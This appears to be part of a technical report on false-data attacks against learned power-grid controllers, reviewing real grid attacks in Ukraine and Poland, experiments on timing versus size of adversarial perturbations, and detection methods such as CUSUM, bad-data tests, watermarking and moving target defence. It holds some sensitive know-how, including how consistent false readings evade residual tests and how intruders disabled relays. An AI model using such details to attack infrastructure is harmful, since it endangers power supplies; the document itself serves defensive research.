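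Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the utility's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, even though they were carrying less power than their emergency ratings allowed. The ratings assumed clear ground under the lines, but the trees had grown too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators had other sources of information. A neighbouring utility phoned at 2:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarm for it. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the control room that this affected its alarms. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second view, had no working state estimator for most of the afternoon.

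Shortly before 4:06 a relay disconnected another major line because it registered the line's heavy flow and low voltage as a fault. The cascade then spread across the region within minutes. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line was disconnected could have prevented the cascade. Automatic load shedding had not done this because it responded to low frequency, and the local problem was overloaded lines and low voltage.

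The operators had almost two hours between the loss of their alarms and the cascade, and the grid withstood several failures in that time. This supports the view that one mistake rarely causes a blackout. But the safeguards were less independent than they seemed. One undetected software fault undermined the operators' judgement, and a relay acting on accurate local measurements helped spread the failure.

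### The attacks on Ukraine and Poland

Real attacks on power systems provide more evidence about how attackers prepare than about false measurements. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, after months inside their networks, and used them to open circuit breakers. They therefore attacked commands rather than observations. According to Huang and colleagues, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours and about 225,000 customers lost power. Crews restored the supply by closing the breakers by hand at the substations.

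A second attack, on 17 December 2016, used more advanced malware and cut off part of Kyiv for just over an hour. In both cases customers noticed at once, but manual control kept the outages short. A utility that automates its substations and no longer has enough staff to operate them by hand would lose some of that protection.

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first of these attacks, intruders struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland during a period of cold and snowstorms. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity response teams, describes the aim as purely destructive in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The farms lost contact with the distribution operators but kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have remained stable even if they had all stopped.

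Security software at the large plant, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data. The attack took place on one day, but the first suspicious activity at the plant dated from March. The security software had also recorded a probable attempt to steal passwords months before December. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible for the earlier and later activity.

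After an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant. The intruders shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026). Staff began restoring operations at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network. None of the plant's approximately 50,000 residential users lost heat or electricity.

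None of these attacks is known to have involved a learned controller, so they are not evidence of whether such a controller would resist false observations. They do suggest that a brief attack can take long preparation. A single-step perturbation may leave almost no trace in the residuals, but an intruder who spends months gaining access may leave traces in login records and security alerts. In Poland, some such traces existed well before December, but the attack still went ahead.

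The Polish case also shows that a relay's independence from the controller does not guarantee protection. At two sites the intruders disabled protective relays by deleting files that the devices needed, without having to feed them false measurements. CERT Polska notes that the default account the intruders used would have been inactive if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. A relay that does not use the controller's inputs is a strong safeguard when those inputs are manipulated, but an intruder who can reach both devices may be able to switch the relay off.

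## Is it timing or size that does the damage?

When a few false observations black out a simulated grid and a month of small ones does not, timing is only one possible reason. The few may also have been further from the truth, or better chosen to push the controller towards a harmful action. A defender can easily run a check for impossible values, which catches large errors at any hour, but extra scrutiny at critical moments is worthwhile only if timing itself causes much of the damage. Most experiments so far vary two or three of these factors at once.

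### Constant and selective perturbations on a small grid

Tjhay and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They tested a learned controller that relieves congestion on a 14-substation grid, using 35 episodes of up to 8,064 time steps (four weeks) each.

Three programs supplied false observations. One imitated random faults that lasted 30 minutes on average, another made small changes at every time step, and the third had learned when to intervene.

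The small constant changes did little harm. On a scale where 100% means no loss, reward and survival both stayed above 90%. The selective program reduced all three of the study's performance measures to below 30%.

This is weaker evidence for timing than it looks, because the two programs also differed in how often they altered the controller's actions. The constant changes altered 1.7 actions per 1,000 time steps, or about 14 in a full four-week episode. The selective program altered 53.4 per 1,000. Even if its episodes ended after 30% of the four weeks, that makes about 130 altered actions, nine times as many in less than a third of the time. A controller with nine times as many altered actions will probably do worse, whatever their timing.

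The count does not rule out timing, because a program that waits until the controller is close to choosing a different action will alter more actions. Timing could also explain why the small changes did so little, because a small error rarely changes what the controller does on a lightly loaded grid.

Size is the bigger problem. The selective program could also replace readings with zero or with very large values. In the earlier example, where residuals have a standard deviation of four megawatts, a reading of zero on a line that carries 100 megawatts is off by 25 standard deviations. That is about 312 nats of evidence in one time step, against a CUSUM threshold of about nine. A reading of several thousand megawatts on the same line would fail even a simple range check. Zero is a little harder to judge because a disconnected line carries nothing, but in that case its switch should be open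 and the neighbouring meters should show its share of the flow.

Tjhay and colleagues ran no detector, so nobody knows how much of the damage would remain after a range check removed the impossible values. Very little might remain, or most of it might if the program relied mainly on modest changes at bad moments.

We can learn more about duration from their recovery measurements. In one example, the controller's recovery times were about 20 time steps (100 minutes) and 200 time steps (nearly 17 hours). The random faults lasted six time steps on average, so even the shorter recovery took more than three times as long. Recovery times can make a controller look better than it is, because a blackout ends the episode and leaves no recovery to measure in the worst cases.

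### When small changes are enough

Another experiment showed that small changes at every time step can do severe damage. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, changed the observations of a different line-switching controller by about 5%. Its average reward over 200 test runs fell from 202 to 42, a loss of 79%. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 169.

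The random noise and the deliberate changes had the same size limit and duration, and neither was timed for particular moments. They differed in direction, because the deliberate changes were calculated to move the controller away from its normal choice. Results varied so much between runs that the loss from random noise could be due to chance, but the loss from the deliberate changes is far too large to be explained that way.

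However, the experiment started with a weak controller. With true data, it survived an average of only 18 time steps, or an hour and a half, while the former competition winner that Pan and colleagues tested lasted 813 steps on the 14-substation grid. The deliberate changes cut survival from 18 steps to five, but that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, given the spread between runs. The drop in reward is therefore much better evidence than the drop in survival.

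Chen and colleagues also noticed that the controller gave its best few actions very similar values, which made it easy to get it to switch from one to another. A controller that valued one action well above the rest would be harder to mislead with a 5% change. Such a gap may partly explain why the controller in the four-week episodes was so much steadier, though the two studies also calculated the changes differently.

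In a second test, the controllers had to keep voltages within limits on a 39-node grid. Two learned controllers faced the same 5% changes as a conventional one that plans its actions with a simplified model of the grid. The learned controllers' rewards (higher is better) fell from −2.9 to −15.4 and from −1.4 to −8.2, while the conventional controller's fell from −1.4 to −2.4. A perturbation that does little harm to one controller can severely impair another, so a utility can learn little about its own system from a size limit that was safe in one study.

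### Measuring vulnerability one situation at a time

In an earlier study, *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (2021), Zheng, Yan and colleagues tested line-switching controllers on grids with 14 and 118 nodes. According to a later review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), they perturbed selected periods instead of every time step, and the controller's performance fell by 32.1%.

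They judged a period by how far the value of the preferred action exceeded the values of all the others. This measure suits a grid better than the action gap from the Atari experiments, which compares the best action with the worst.

The 32.1% loss shows that perturbing selected periods is enough to do real harm. Attributing the loss to the selection would require a comparison with equally large changes in randomly chosen periods, which the Atari experiments also lacked.

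Zheng and colleagues also proposed several vulnerability indices, and found the greatest degradation when one of them took an abnormal value. The review prints one of these, abbreviated EPD, as

EPD = (1/M) × Σᵢ πᵢ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)

Here M is the number of situations examined, πᵢ is the probability of falsified situation i, and Rᵢ and R′ᵢ are the controller's rewards before and after the attack. A companion index, EPDR, divides each loss by the original reward, which makes situations with large and small rewards comparable.

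Suppose an attack lowers the reward from 100 to 98 in a common situation, which has a probability of 0.99, and from 100 to 20 in a rare one, which has a probability of 0.01. The probability-weighted losses are 1.98 and 0.80, so the common situation contributes more than twice as much to the average even though its loss is trivial. Because an average can hide the rare, severe losses that matter here, a defender should also list the largest individual losses.

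Dividing by M is also a problem because, if the probabilities add up to one, the weighted sum is already an average. The extra division makes EPD depend on how many situations are listed. In the example, EPD is 1.39. Splitting the common situation into ten nearly identical ones lowers it to 0.25, although nothing about the grid has changed. EPD can compare controllers on a fixed list of situations, but its absolute value means little.

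### Choosing the line instead of the moment

People also cite the attacks of Pan and colleagues as evidence that a few well-chosen interventions are enough to do damage. Their learned adversary could disconnect one line at most once every 50 time steps, a little over four hours. It could attack only about a sixth of the lines, excluding any whose loss causes an immediate blackout.

The adversary was compared with one that picked lines at random and one that favoured heavily loaded lines. The controllers were the winners of two L2RPN competitions in 2020. The larger grid is a 36-substation part of the standard 118-node grid. The table gives the average number of time steps before a blackout. The columns come from different set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

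| Adversary | First winner, 14 substations | First winner, 36 substations | Second winner, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

In the first column, the learned adversary could make at most four disconnections before the average blackout, compared with seven for the random one. In the second column, random disconnections already did nearly all the damage, and the learned adversary's lead of 20 steps is only about twice its standard error. The gap is largest in the third column, where the learned adversary usually needed only one disconnection.

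All three adversaries were limited to one disconnection every 50 steps, and the learned one chose which line to disconnect. Its advantage therefore comes mostly from picking the right target, and is little evidence about the value of picking the right moment.

These attacks are also of little use for studying detection, because both the operators and the controller can see that a line is disconnected. The N-1 rule is meant to keep a single disconnection from causing a blackout. Such blackouts happened often, which suggests that the controllers were running the simulated grid with too little spare capacity.

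One result that probably does carry over to false readings is that a high score in normal operation does not guarantee robustness. In a separate comparison with true data and no attack, the first winner survived for 790 time steps and the third-placed controller from the same competition for 451. Against an adversary trained on the winner, the winner lasted 18 steps and the third-placed controller 98. This is surely partly because the adversary had practised on the winner, but an adversary trained on a much weaker controller also reduced the winner's reward more than the third-placed controller's. Pan and colleagues later made the winner much more robust by training it against their adversary.

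These results are five years old, and newer controllers handle lost lines far better. In the 2026 competition, each of three regions lost a line at random times, nominally 32 hours apart. The most heavily loaded line in a region was four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues turned off their controller's method for preventing attacks, the controller faced about three attacks a week and still completed 679 of 764 practice weeks (89%).

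That is a milder test than one disconnection every four hours, and the controller simulates its options before acting, so the improvement has more than one cause. The attacks also came at random times, so the result doesn't settle the question of timing. Krame Kadurha and colleagues suggest that a natural next step is an attacker who adapts both timing and targets.

### Blocked signals, where size plays no part

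The cleanest evidence on timing comes from outside the power sector. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who blocks control signals without falsifying them. While the channel is blocked, the motor keeps repeating the last command it received. Because the attacker sends no false values, only the timing and duration of the blocking can explain the damage.

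The researchers simulated three systems that a controller must keep balanced: a pendulum, a cart with a pole on top, and a drone that moves in two dimensions. A program learned when to block and was penalized for blocking a large share of the time. They compared it with a fixed schedule of bursts and with a simple rule that started blocking as soon as doing so would push the system away from balance. They mainly measured the total blocking time per crash.

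Against a conventional controller, learned timing saved almost no blocking time on two of the three systems. The learned program needed 1.14 seconds of blocking on the pendulum and 0.88 on the cart, compared with 1.08 and 0.89 for the simple rule. The difference was large only on the drone, where the learned program needed 0.76 seconds and the simple rule needed 2.07. The learned program also crashed the drone in every episode, while the simple rule did so in only 58%.

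The learned program's behaviour explains these numbers. On the pendulum and the cart, it blocked continuously from the first time step of every episode, so it had found no better time to start. It needed 34 and 35 steps of blocking to crash 95% of episodes, compared with 30 for an attacker who simply blocked from the start. The drone can fail by tilting, drifting sideways or changing height, which seems to make timing matter more. On the drone, the program usually waited one step and split its blocking into 1.8 periods on average.

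Results were mixed against the learned controllers, which also decided how long to wait before the next update. On the cart, learned timing beat both simple methods on average for all three controllers, though for one the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. On the drone, it was clearly better against one controller, but against the other two the fixed schedule of bursts needed only about half as much blocking time. A better schedule may still exist for those two. Haroon and colleagues suspect that their reward encouraged the program that learned the timing to block too much near balance.

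They also derived how many missed updates a system can certainly tolerate. Let V measure the squared distance from balance, starting at V₀ and reaching failure at V_crit. If one missed update can multiply the distance by at most G, it multiplies V by at most G², and N missed updates multiply it by at most G²ᴺ. A crash therefore requires

N ≥ log(V_crit / V₀) / (2 log G)

For the pendulum, G is 1.22 and the logarithm of V_crit/V₀ is 3.29, so the formula gives 8.3, meaning that a crash requires at least nine missed updates. In simulation, it took 30 to crash 95% of episodes. The formula describes a simplified linear model, so it is only a guide to the real system, but a defender can calculate the minimum in advance and raise an alarm well before that many updates are missed.

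By the same reasoning, the bound on V for a given number of missed updates is highest when they are consecutive, because each update that gets through lets the controller pull the system back towards balance. This is the worst case the formula allows, and the drone shows that the most effective real schedule can be different.

The pendulum and cart results probably understate how much timing matters for a grid. An uncontrolled pendulum falls within seconds, so almost every moment is critical and an attacker gains little by choosing one. A grid usually tolerates inaction for much longer. In the 2026 competition, a controller that never did anything still completed 152 of the 764 practice weeks. Because the stakes vary so much from moment to moment on a grid, an attacker has far more to gain from timing. The pendulum and cart results are still a good reason not to assume that a cleverly timed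 attack does more damage than a continuous one until someone has measured both.

### A fair comparison

The missing experiment would keep the size and kind of the false readings fixed, vary their timing and duration separately, and run a detector throughout. The table shows one way to do this on a simulated grid, using the line from the earlier examples. The last column gives the average evidence available to a detector that is given the shift in advance.

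| False readings | Error in each | When | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 megawatts | Random moment | 4.5 nats |
| One | 12 megawatts | Critical moment | 4.5 nats |
| 36 in a row (three hours) | 2 megawatts | Random period | 4.5 nats |
| 36 in a row (three hours) | 2 megawatts | Period that includes a critical moment | 4.5 nats |
| One | 2 megawatts | Critical moment | 0.125 nats |

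The two single errors of 12 megawatts differ only in timing, so comparing them shows the effect of timing. At the critical moment, comparing the single errors of 12 and two megawatts shows the effect of size, and comparing one error of two megawatts with the three-hour run of 36 shows the effect of duration. The single 12-megawatt error and the three-hour run leave the same amount of evidence, so any difference in harm between them would show whether a defender should worry more about concentrated errors or spread-out ones.

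A full version of the experiment would falsify several measurements at once, so the direction of the changes would need as much care as their size. Chen and colleagues' comparison with random noise is a good model. Every deliberate perturbation should have a random counterpart with the same size limit, duration and starting time. The researchers should also define a critical moment beforehand, using the simulator's true data, such as how close the grid is to its limits and how many remedies remain. If they chose the critical moments afterwards by looking for the most damage, timing would appear to matter even if it didn't.

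The experiment should also include physical checks. One measure, described in the 2023 review, is the share of test situations in which no perturbation can both mislead the model and satisfy the power balance, the equipment limits and the bad-data check. Reporting that share separately for quiet and critical moments would show whether the controller is hard to mislead at critical moments or only at quiet ones, when an attack would achieve nothing anyway.

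The number of runs matters too. With 35 episodes, a measured blackout rate of 30% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Krame Kadurha and colleagues made a more precise comparison by running each version of their controller on the same 764 scenarios with the same random seeds and counting the scenarios whose outcome changed. Removing one component lowered the number of completed weeks from 706 to 682, only three percentage points, but 43 scenarios changed from success to failure and only 19 from failure to success. A split this uneven would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. At the same rate, 35 scenarios would have produced about three changed outcomes, too few to conclude anything.

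For each run, the researchers would record the energy that customers did not receive and the times of the first alarm and first overload. The detectors should include a stateless one and CUSUM, both set to the same false-alarm rate on unaltered data. If runs were scored on survival alone, an attack that an operator could have stopped two hours earlier would get the same score as one that nobody could have noticed.

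Such an experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Five perturbed conditions and one unperturbed control, each with 764 scenarios, come to 4,584 simulated weeks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller took 17,384 seconds to compute 208 weeks, or about 84 seconds per week. At that speed, the controller would need about four and a half days on one machine, not counting the time to run the grid simulator and calculate the perturbations.

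## Can an alarm come before the harm?

A detector prevents harm only if its alarm leaves enough time to act. That time can be a few seconds or several years, depending on what the false readings lead to.

### How quickly different kinds of harm develop

Voltage and frequency emergencies are the fastest. In the Iberian blackout, all alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected within 24 seconds of the first large loss of generation, according to ENTSO-E. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the frequency fell to 48 hertz and triggered automatic load shedding. A detector that receives new readings every five minutes would have had an 8% chance of receiving any in those 24 seconds, so automatic protection has to act without it.

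Overheating leaves more time for an alarm. According to CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, bare conductors take 5 to 20 minutes to complete 63% of their warming after the current rises, a period called the thermal time constant. Fifteen minutes into an overload, the fastest conductors have completed 95% of their warming and the slowest 53%. Emergency ratings reflect this gradual warming, with short-term ratings typically applying for 15 to 30 minutes, or three to six time steps, and long-term ones for two to four hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *POWER Variable Ratings* (2024).

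Some voltage emergencies also take minutes to develop. ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in south eastern part of the Continental Europe power system* (2024) describes how the voltage collapsed across much of Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Croatia at 12:24 on 21 June 2024. Two critical lines had failed 13 minutes apart. One cause, according to *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025) by Montenegro's grid operator, CGES, was that operators in the region did not recognise the grid's weakness between the two failures. The incident involved no false data, but it shows that a few time steps of warning are of little use if nobody understands the readings.

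Wear is much slower. NYISO's *2019 NY Transmission Owner Tie-Line Ratings Report* (2019) assumes that over its 40-year life a conductor spends 300 hours at its long-term emergency temperature and 12.5 hours at its short-term one, and loses at most 10% of its strength. A month at the long-term emergency temperature would use up more than twice the 300 hours. But the readings that are two megawatts too low let the line run only about two degrees too warm, and only when it is fully loaded, so a month of them would do little damage. Each hour of unnecessary redispatch likewise adds a little to the utility's costs.

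The time operators have to respond can vary widely even within one system. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, measured this time in a simulated chemical plant when one sensor's readings stopped updating at the worst moment. Depending on the sensor, the plant shut down after anywhere from 39 minutes to 22 hours, or never became unsafe. A utility could work out the same times for its own meters and most closely monitor those that leave the least time to respond.

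### How large an error has to be

The CUSUM delay formula can also be used in reverse. If harm comes after n time steps, the smallest shift that triggers an alarm by then, on average, is

δ = √(2 log T / n)

where T is again the number of time steps between false alarms. With one false alarm a month, log T is 9.06. If three steps remain before harm, as with a 15-minute emergency rating, δ is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 megawatts in the running example.

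| Time before harm | Time steps | Smallest shift, in standard deviations | In megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 15 minutes | 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 48 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 day | 288 | 0.25 | 1 |

The formula gives an average delay, and it is rough when that delay is only a few steps. With a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, CUSUM would raise the alarm within three steps in only about half to two-thirds of cases, depending on how the utility sets the threshold. For it to do so in nine cases out of ten, the shift would have to be a little over three standard deviations, or 12 to 13 megawatts.

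These times also have to include the response. If an operator needs ten minutes to confirm an alarm and find a remedy, only one of the three steps is left for detection, and the error has to be about 17 megawatts. Making the response faster can therefore help as much as improving the detector.

### Range and rate checks

*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais, 2019) divides detection methods into passive ones, which do not interfere with the system, and active ones, which send it unpredictable commands and check whether the sensors react as expected. The simplest passive methods are range and rate checks. A range check rejects values that the equipment cannot produce, such as 3,000 megawatts on a line built for 100. A rate check rejects changes that are too large for one time step.

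Range checks and rate checks need little more than a list of limits, and they work within a single time step, so they suit large, brief errors. A range check based on physical limits almost never causes a false alarm. The limit for a rate check is harder to set. If random meter errors have a standard deviation of 4 megawatts, the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of 5.7 megawatts, and a limit of 20 megawatts per step would cause three or four false alarms a month on each line from noise alone. Switching also makes flows jump, so the rate check has to take switch positions into account.

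Neither check would help much against a small lasting error, which causes at most one small jump when it starts, or against the tightly limited changes in Broda-Milian and colleagues' year-long test.

Chamanbaz and colleagues describe a more advanced limit check for controllers that plan ahead. It raises an alarm if no available action could keep the system within its limits over the planning period. On a grid, this check would flag a reading that implied the limits were impossible to meet, but it would miss one that hid an overload.

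### The bad-data test and its blind spot

State estimation is a stronger check because it compares each reading with all the others. Its bad-data test raises an alarm if the residuals are too large, either in total (the chi-squared detector) or for any one meter. The test needs more measurements than unknowns and an accurate model of the grid. It checks each time step separately, so it can detect a brief perturbation as easily as one step of a long one.

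Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simplified 14-node grid. When someone changed readings without regard to the grid's physics, the residuals were about 17 times their normal size. A detector that used the residuals caught 99% of these cases but also raised false alarms on 6% of the unaltered data. Because the false readings produced such large residuals, a higher threshold would probably have missed few of them.

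As in the slow-ramp experiments, the test fails when the false readings agree with one another, because the estimator fits the false condition as closely as the true one, so the residuals stay the same. The same detector flagged only 7% of such readings, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. In a more realistic simulation with 118 nodes, the chi-squared total stayed at 417, below the alarm threshold of 539.

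Waiting longer does not help detect false readings whose residuals never change, because it adds no evidence. But producing such readings takes detailed, up-to-date knowledge of the grid. Hoque and colleagues found that false readings based on partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, since they were large and contradicted one another.

The test on single meters can also raise frequent false alarms on a large grid. A common rule flags any residual larger than three standard deviations. If 700 meters are free of tampering and their residuals are Gaussian and roughly independent, this rule will flag at least one of them in about 85% of time steps. A control room with that many meters needs a higher limit, which makes the test less sensitive to an error in any one meter.

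### Physical patterns and independent sources

A grid condition can be possible but unlikely. Demand tends to rise and fall together across a region, and the laws of power flow link the voltages and angles at different nodes. The fixed-reference test that detected slow ramps in Hoque and colleagues' experiments uses these relationships. On the 14-node grid, six patterns of joint variation were enough to describe 27 voltages and angles.

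This test can work on a single time step or a slow ramp. An error of about 0.36 degrees in one voltage angle was enough to push the estimate's departure from these patterns three standard deviations above normal. Accumulating evidence over time made smaller errors detectable. The test detected 100% of lasting errors of 0.25 degrees and 50% of those of 0.1 degrees, compared with 50% and 8% for the test that follows recent trends. It raised a false alarm in 5.3% of runs of 40 time steps.

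The patterns must come from clean data, and choosing how many to use is difficult. On the 118-node grid, a common rule would have kept 165 patterns and produced a badly calibrated detector. The researchers instead chose eight by checking the number against separate clean data.

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks combinations of readings that should always cancel out. For example, if 100 megawatts flow into a node and 60 and 40 flow out, the inflow minus the two outflows is zero. The method learns these combinations from recent measurements, so it does not need an exact model of the grid. It raises an alarm when the readings no longer cancel out.

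They found that this information can be destroyed when analysts divide each measurement by its own typical variation, as they often do to put large and small values on the same scale. If the three flows in the example typically vary by 20, 10 and 5 megawatts, they become 5, 6 and 8, which no longer balance. Li and colleagues instead divide all the readings from one time step by the same number, which preserves the balance. Their method scored higher than four other detectors on grids of 14 to 118 nodes. It could be useful for detecting small errors in the readings, which matter because some large mistakes in the grid's estimated condition barely change the readings.

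Measurements that the attacker has not falsified offer another check. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, analysed recordings from a large US water utility and found more than 4,000 significantly correlated pairs of signals. Using one signal to help predict a closely related one limited the error that an attacker could introduce without raising an alarm, if the attacker controlled only one of the two.

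Network traffic can also serve as a separate source of evidence, but only for some attacks. Hoque and colleagues monitored the addresses, timing and types of messages in real control-system traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, their detector caught 98% of the two-minute periods in which someone blocked reports and 87% of those in which someone replayed old messages. It caught only 11 to 35% of the periods in which someone changed the values in messages, because it did not use those values. Traffic monitoring therefore adds little protection against false readings in otherwise normal messages.

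### Watermarking

Watermarking is an active method in which the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. A monitor with a copy of the signal checks the readings for its effect, which is missing if the readings are replayed or fabricated.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the method with two tests. In effect, the first subtracts everything the model predicts, including the echo, and checks that only ordinary noise remains. The second subtracts everything except the echo and checks that the remainder is larger by the right amount. *Smart Grids Secured By Dynamic Watermarking* (2024) points out that the defender has to know how the grid responds to the signal, and that the response has to be close to linear so that the watermark does not interfere with normal operation.

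Detection is usually slow because the signal has to be small. Suppose the watermark makes the flow on a line vary with a standard deviation of one megawatt, while the ordinary residuals have a standard deviation of four. For a single test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a monitor needs about 300 time steps, a little over a day, to detect a missing echo in 90% of cases. If the echo were as large as the noise, about 20 steps would be enough, but the operator would have to disturb the grid considerably just to monitor it. *DynaMark* (2025), which applies the method to industrial machine tools, proposes adjusting the strength of the watermark to current conditions. A grid operator could use a stronger signal when the readings look suspicious and a weaker one the rest of the time.

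Watermarking is therefore better suited to long manipulation than to brief perturbations, but it does not suit every kind of long manipulation. If someone subtracts two megawatts from each true reading, the readings still contain the watermark's echo, so the defender has to rely on the ordinary residuals. An operator can add small random variations to a generator's output but not to the status of a line, which is either connected or disconnected. A controller that only switches lines would therefore need a generator or battery to carry the watermark.

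### Changing the grid's configuration

The bad-data test fails only against an attacker who knows the grid well, so a defender can restore some of the test's effectiveness by changing the grid. *Moving target defence* does this with devices attached to power lines that adjust the lines' reactance, which largely determines how power divides between parallel paths. False readings that fitted the old configuration then no longer fit, and the residuals grow.

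Suppose two identical parallel lines carry 50 megawatts each. If the operator raises the reactance of one by 20%, that line carries about 45 megawatts and the other about 55. Readings that still show 50 megawatts on each line are wrong by about 4.5 megawatts each, slightly more than the ordinary noise. If the two residuals are independent, CUSUM set to give one false alarm a month would need about seven time steps, or 35 minutes, to raise an alarm.

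This approach uses the existing detectors and thresholds, so the false-alarm rate should not rise as long as the control room updates its own model at the same moment. Otherwise, genuine readings will look false.

Reactance changes can't easily expose every set of false readings based on the old configuration. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) cites a result that doing so requires at least twice as many lines as unknowns and at least twice as many meters as unknowns. In the simplified model behind that result, the standard 14-node grid has 20 lines and 13 unknowns, and the 118-node grid has 186 lines and 117 unknowns. Both have too few lines, so some false readings would still pass.

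The changes also cost money, because the operator would otherwise choose the reactances that make the grid cheapest to run. According to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), changes that make attacks easier to detect generally raise the operating cost more. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes recent attempts to calculate both the gain in detectability and the cost. Some researchers measure the gain with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also gives the evidence per time step in the CUSUM formula, and others train a neural network to estimate the cost.

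This defence has many chances to expose a month-long manipulation, because the false readings have to remain consistent after every configuration change. It can expose a single-step perturbation only if the configuration has changed since the attacker last learned it. An operator who expects a critical period, such as a heat wave, could change the configuration shortly beforehand, but altering the flows on a heavily loaded grid might use up spare capacity.

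### Detectors that learn from data

Most of the recent research on grids uses neural networks trained to tell true readings from false ones. Many of these are *graph neural networks*, which combine each node's data with data from connected nodes to learn how neighbouring readings normally relate. Others also use data from several successive time steps. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports high accuracy on simulated data, including for slow ramps, and says that the available data limit further progress.

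These detectors need many labelled examples, and utilities have few recordings of real attacks, so researchers usually simulate attacks. Liu, Shen and Li (2025), in *A graph attention network-based framework for dynamic topology change-aware FDIA detection*, simulated 7,500 normal and 7,500 falsified samples for each of two grids, with demand based on New York data. Their detector, which uses both time and network structure, caught 99.4% of the falsified samples on the 14-node grid and 96.9% on the 118-node grid. The share of its alarms that were correct implies false-alarm rates of about 0.1% and 3.9%. The lower rate is based on only about two false alarms in the test data, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

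Liu and colleagues' most useful result concerns changes to the grid's layout, such as a line going out for maintenance. Their detector was still right about 99% of the time after large changes. After even a small change to the 14-node grid, one earlier detector still caught 99.6% of the falsified samples, but judging from the published figures, it also raised an alarm on about 93% of the normal ones. Noise affected Liu and colleagues' detector more than layout changes did. With the most noise they describe, its accuracy on the smaller grid fell to 89%, and the implied false-alarm rate rose to about 11%.

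A utility that combines an older learned detector with deliberate configuration changes could therefore make its monitoring worse. It would have to test the detector on every configuration it plans to use.

Knowing which readings are false is harder than knowing that some are. Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, tested a detector on grids of 118 and 300 nodes. Its best F1 score was 93.9% for detecting false data but 85.0% for locating it. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) explains that operators who do not know where the false readings are cannot rely on any of the data to correct the problem. They may still be able to switch off the controller, but finding the bad meter takes up some of the time before harm.

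Hoque and colleagues' scores fell on later data partly because the baseline was outdated. Shuffling the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets also puts nearly identical moments in both, which inflates a detector's scores. All five kinds of detector they compared had lower F1 scores on later data than on shuffled data, by 0.05 to 0.12. The detector that used several time steps scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, and fell the most, to 0.87. On later data, the four best kinds differed by only 0.03, so the test procedure affected the scores more than the choice among those four did.

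The test also has to measure speed. Liu and colleagues designed their detector to process new measurements in batches and accept a slight delay. The delay is harmless when false readings last a month, but it could use up all the available time when an overload trips a line after 15 minutes.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Half the samples in Liu and colleagues' test data were falsified, whereas almost none would be on a real grid. If one time step in a month were falsified, the detector for the 118-node grid, with its false-alarm rate of 3.9%, would raise about 334 false alarms and probably one correct one. Only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 96% in the test. The detector for the smaller grid would raise only nine or ten false alarms, but about 90% of its alarms would still be false.

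Counting alarms would again reveal a long manipulation. If the detector for the 118-node grid worked as well on real data as on simulated data, it would raise an alarm in about 279 of 288 time steps during a full day of false readings, compared with 11 on a normal day.

The table below converts several of the reported rates into false alarms per day, assuming one check every five minutes, or every two minutes for network traffic.

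| Method | Study | What it detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals, 14 nodes | Hoque and colleagues | 99% of inconsistent false readings | 6.2% of samples | 18 |
| Normal patterns, 14 nodes | Hoque and colleagues | All 50 of the slowest ramps | 5.3% of 40-step runs | 0.4 |
| Network traffic | Hoque and colleagues | 98% of periods with blocked reports | 2.4% of periods | 17 |
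| Learned detector, 14 nodes | Liu and colleagues | 99.4% of falsified samples | 0.1% of samples | 0.3 |
| Learned detector, 118 nodes | Liu and colleagues | 96.9% of falsified samples | 3.9% of samples | 11 |

The detection rates are not comparable, because each test used different false data. An attacker who knew about a detector would avoid the kind of false data it catches best.

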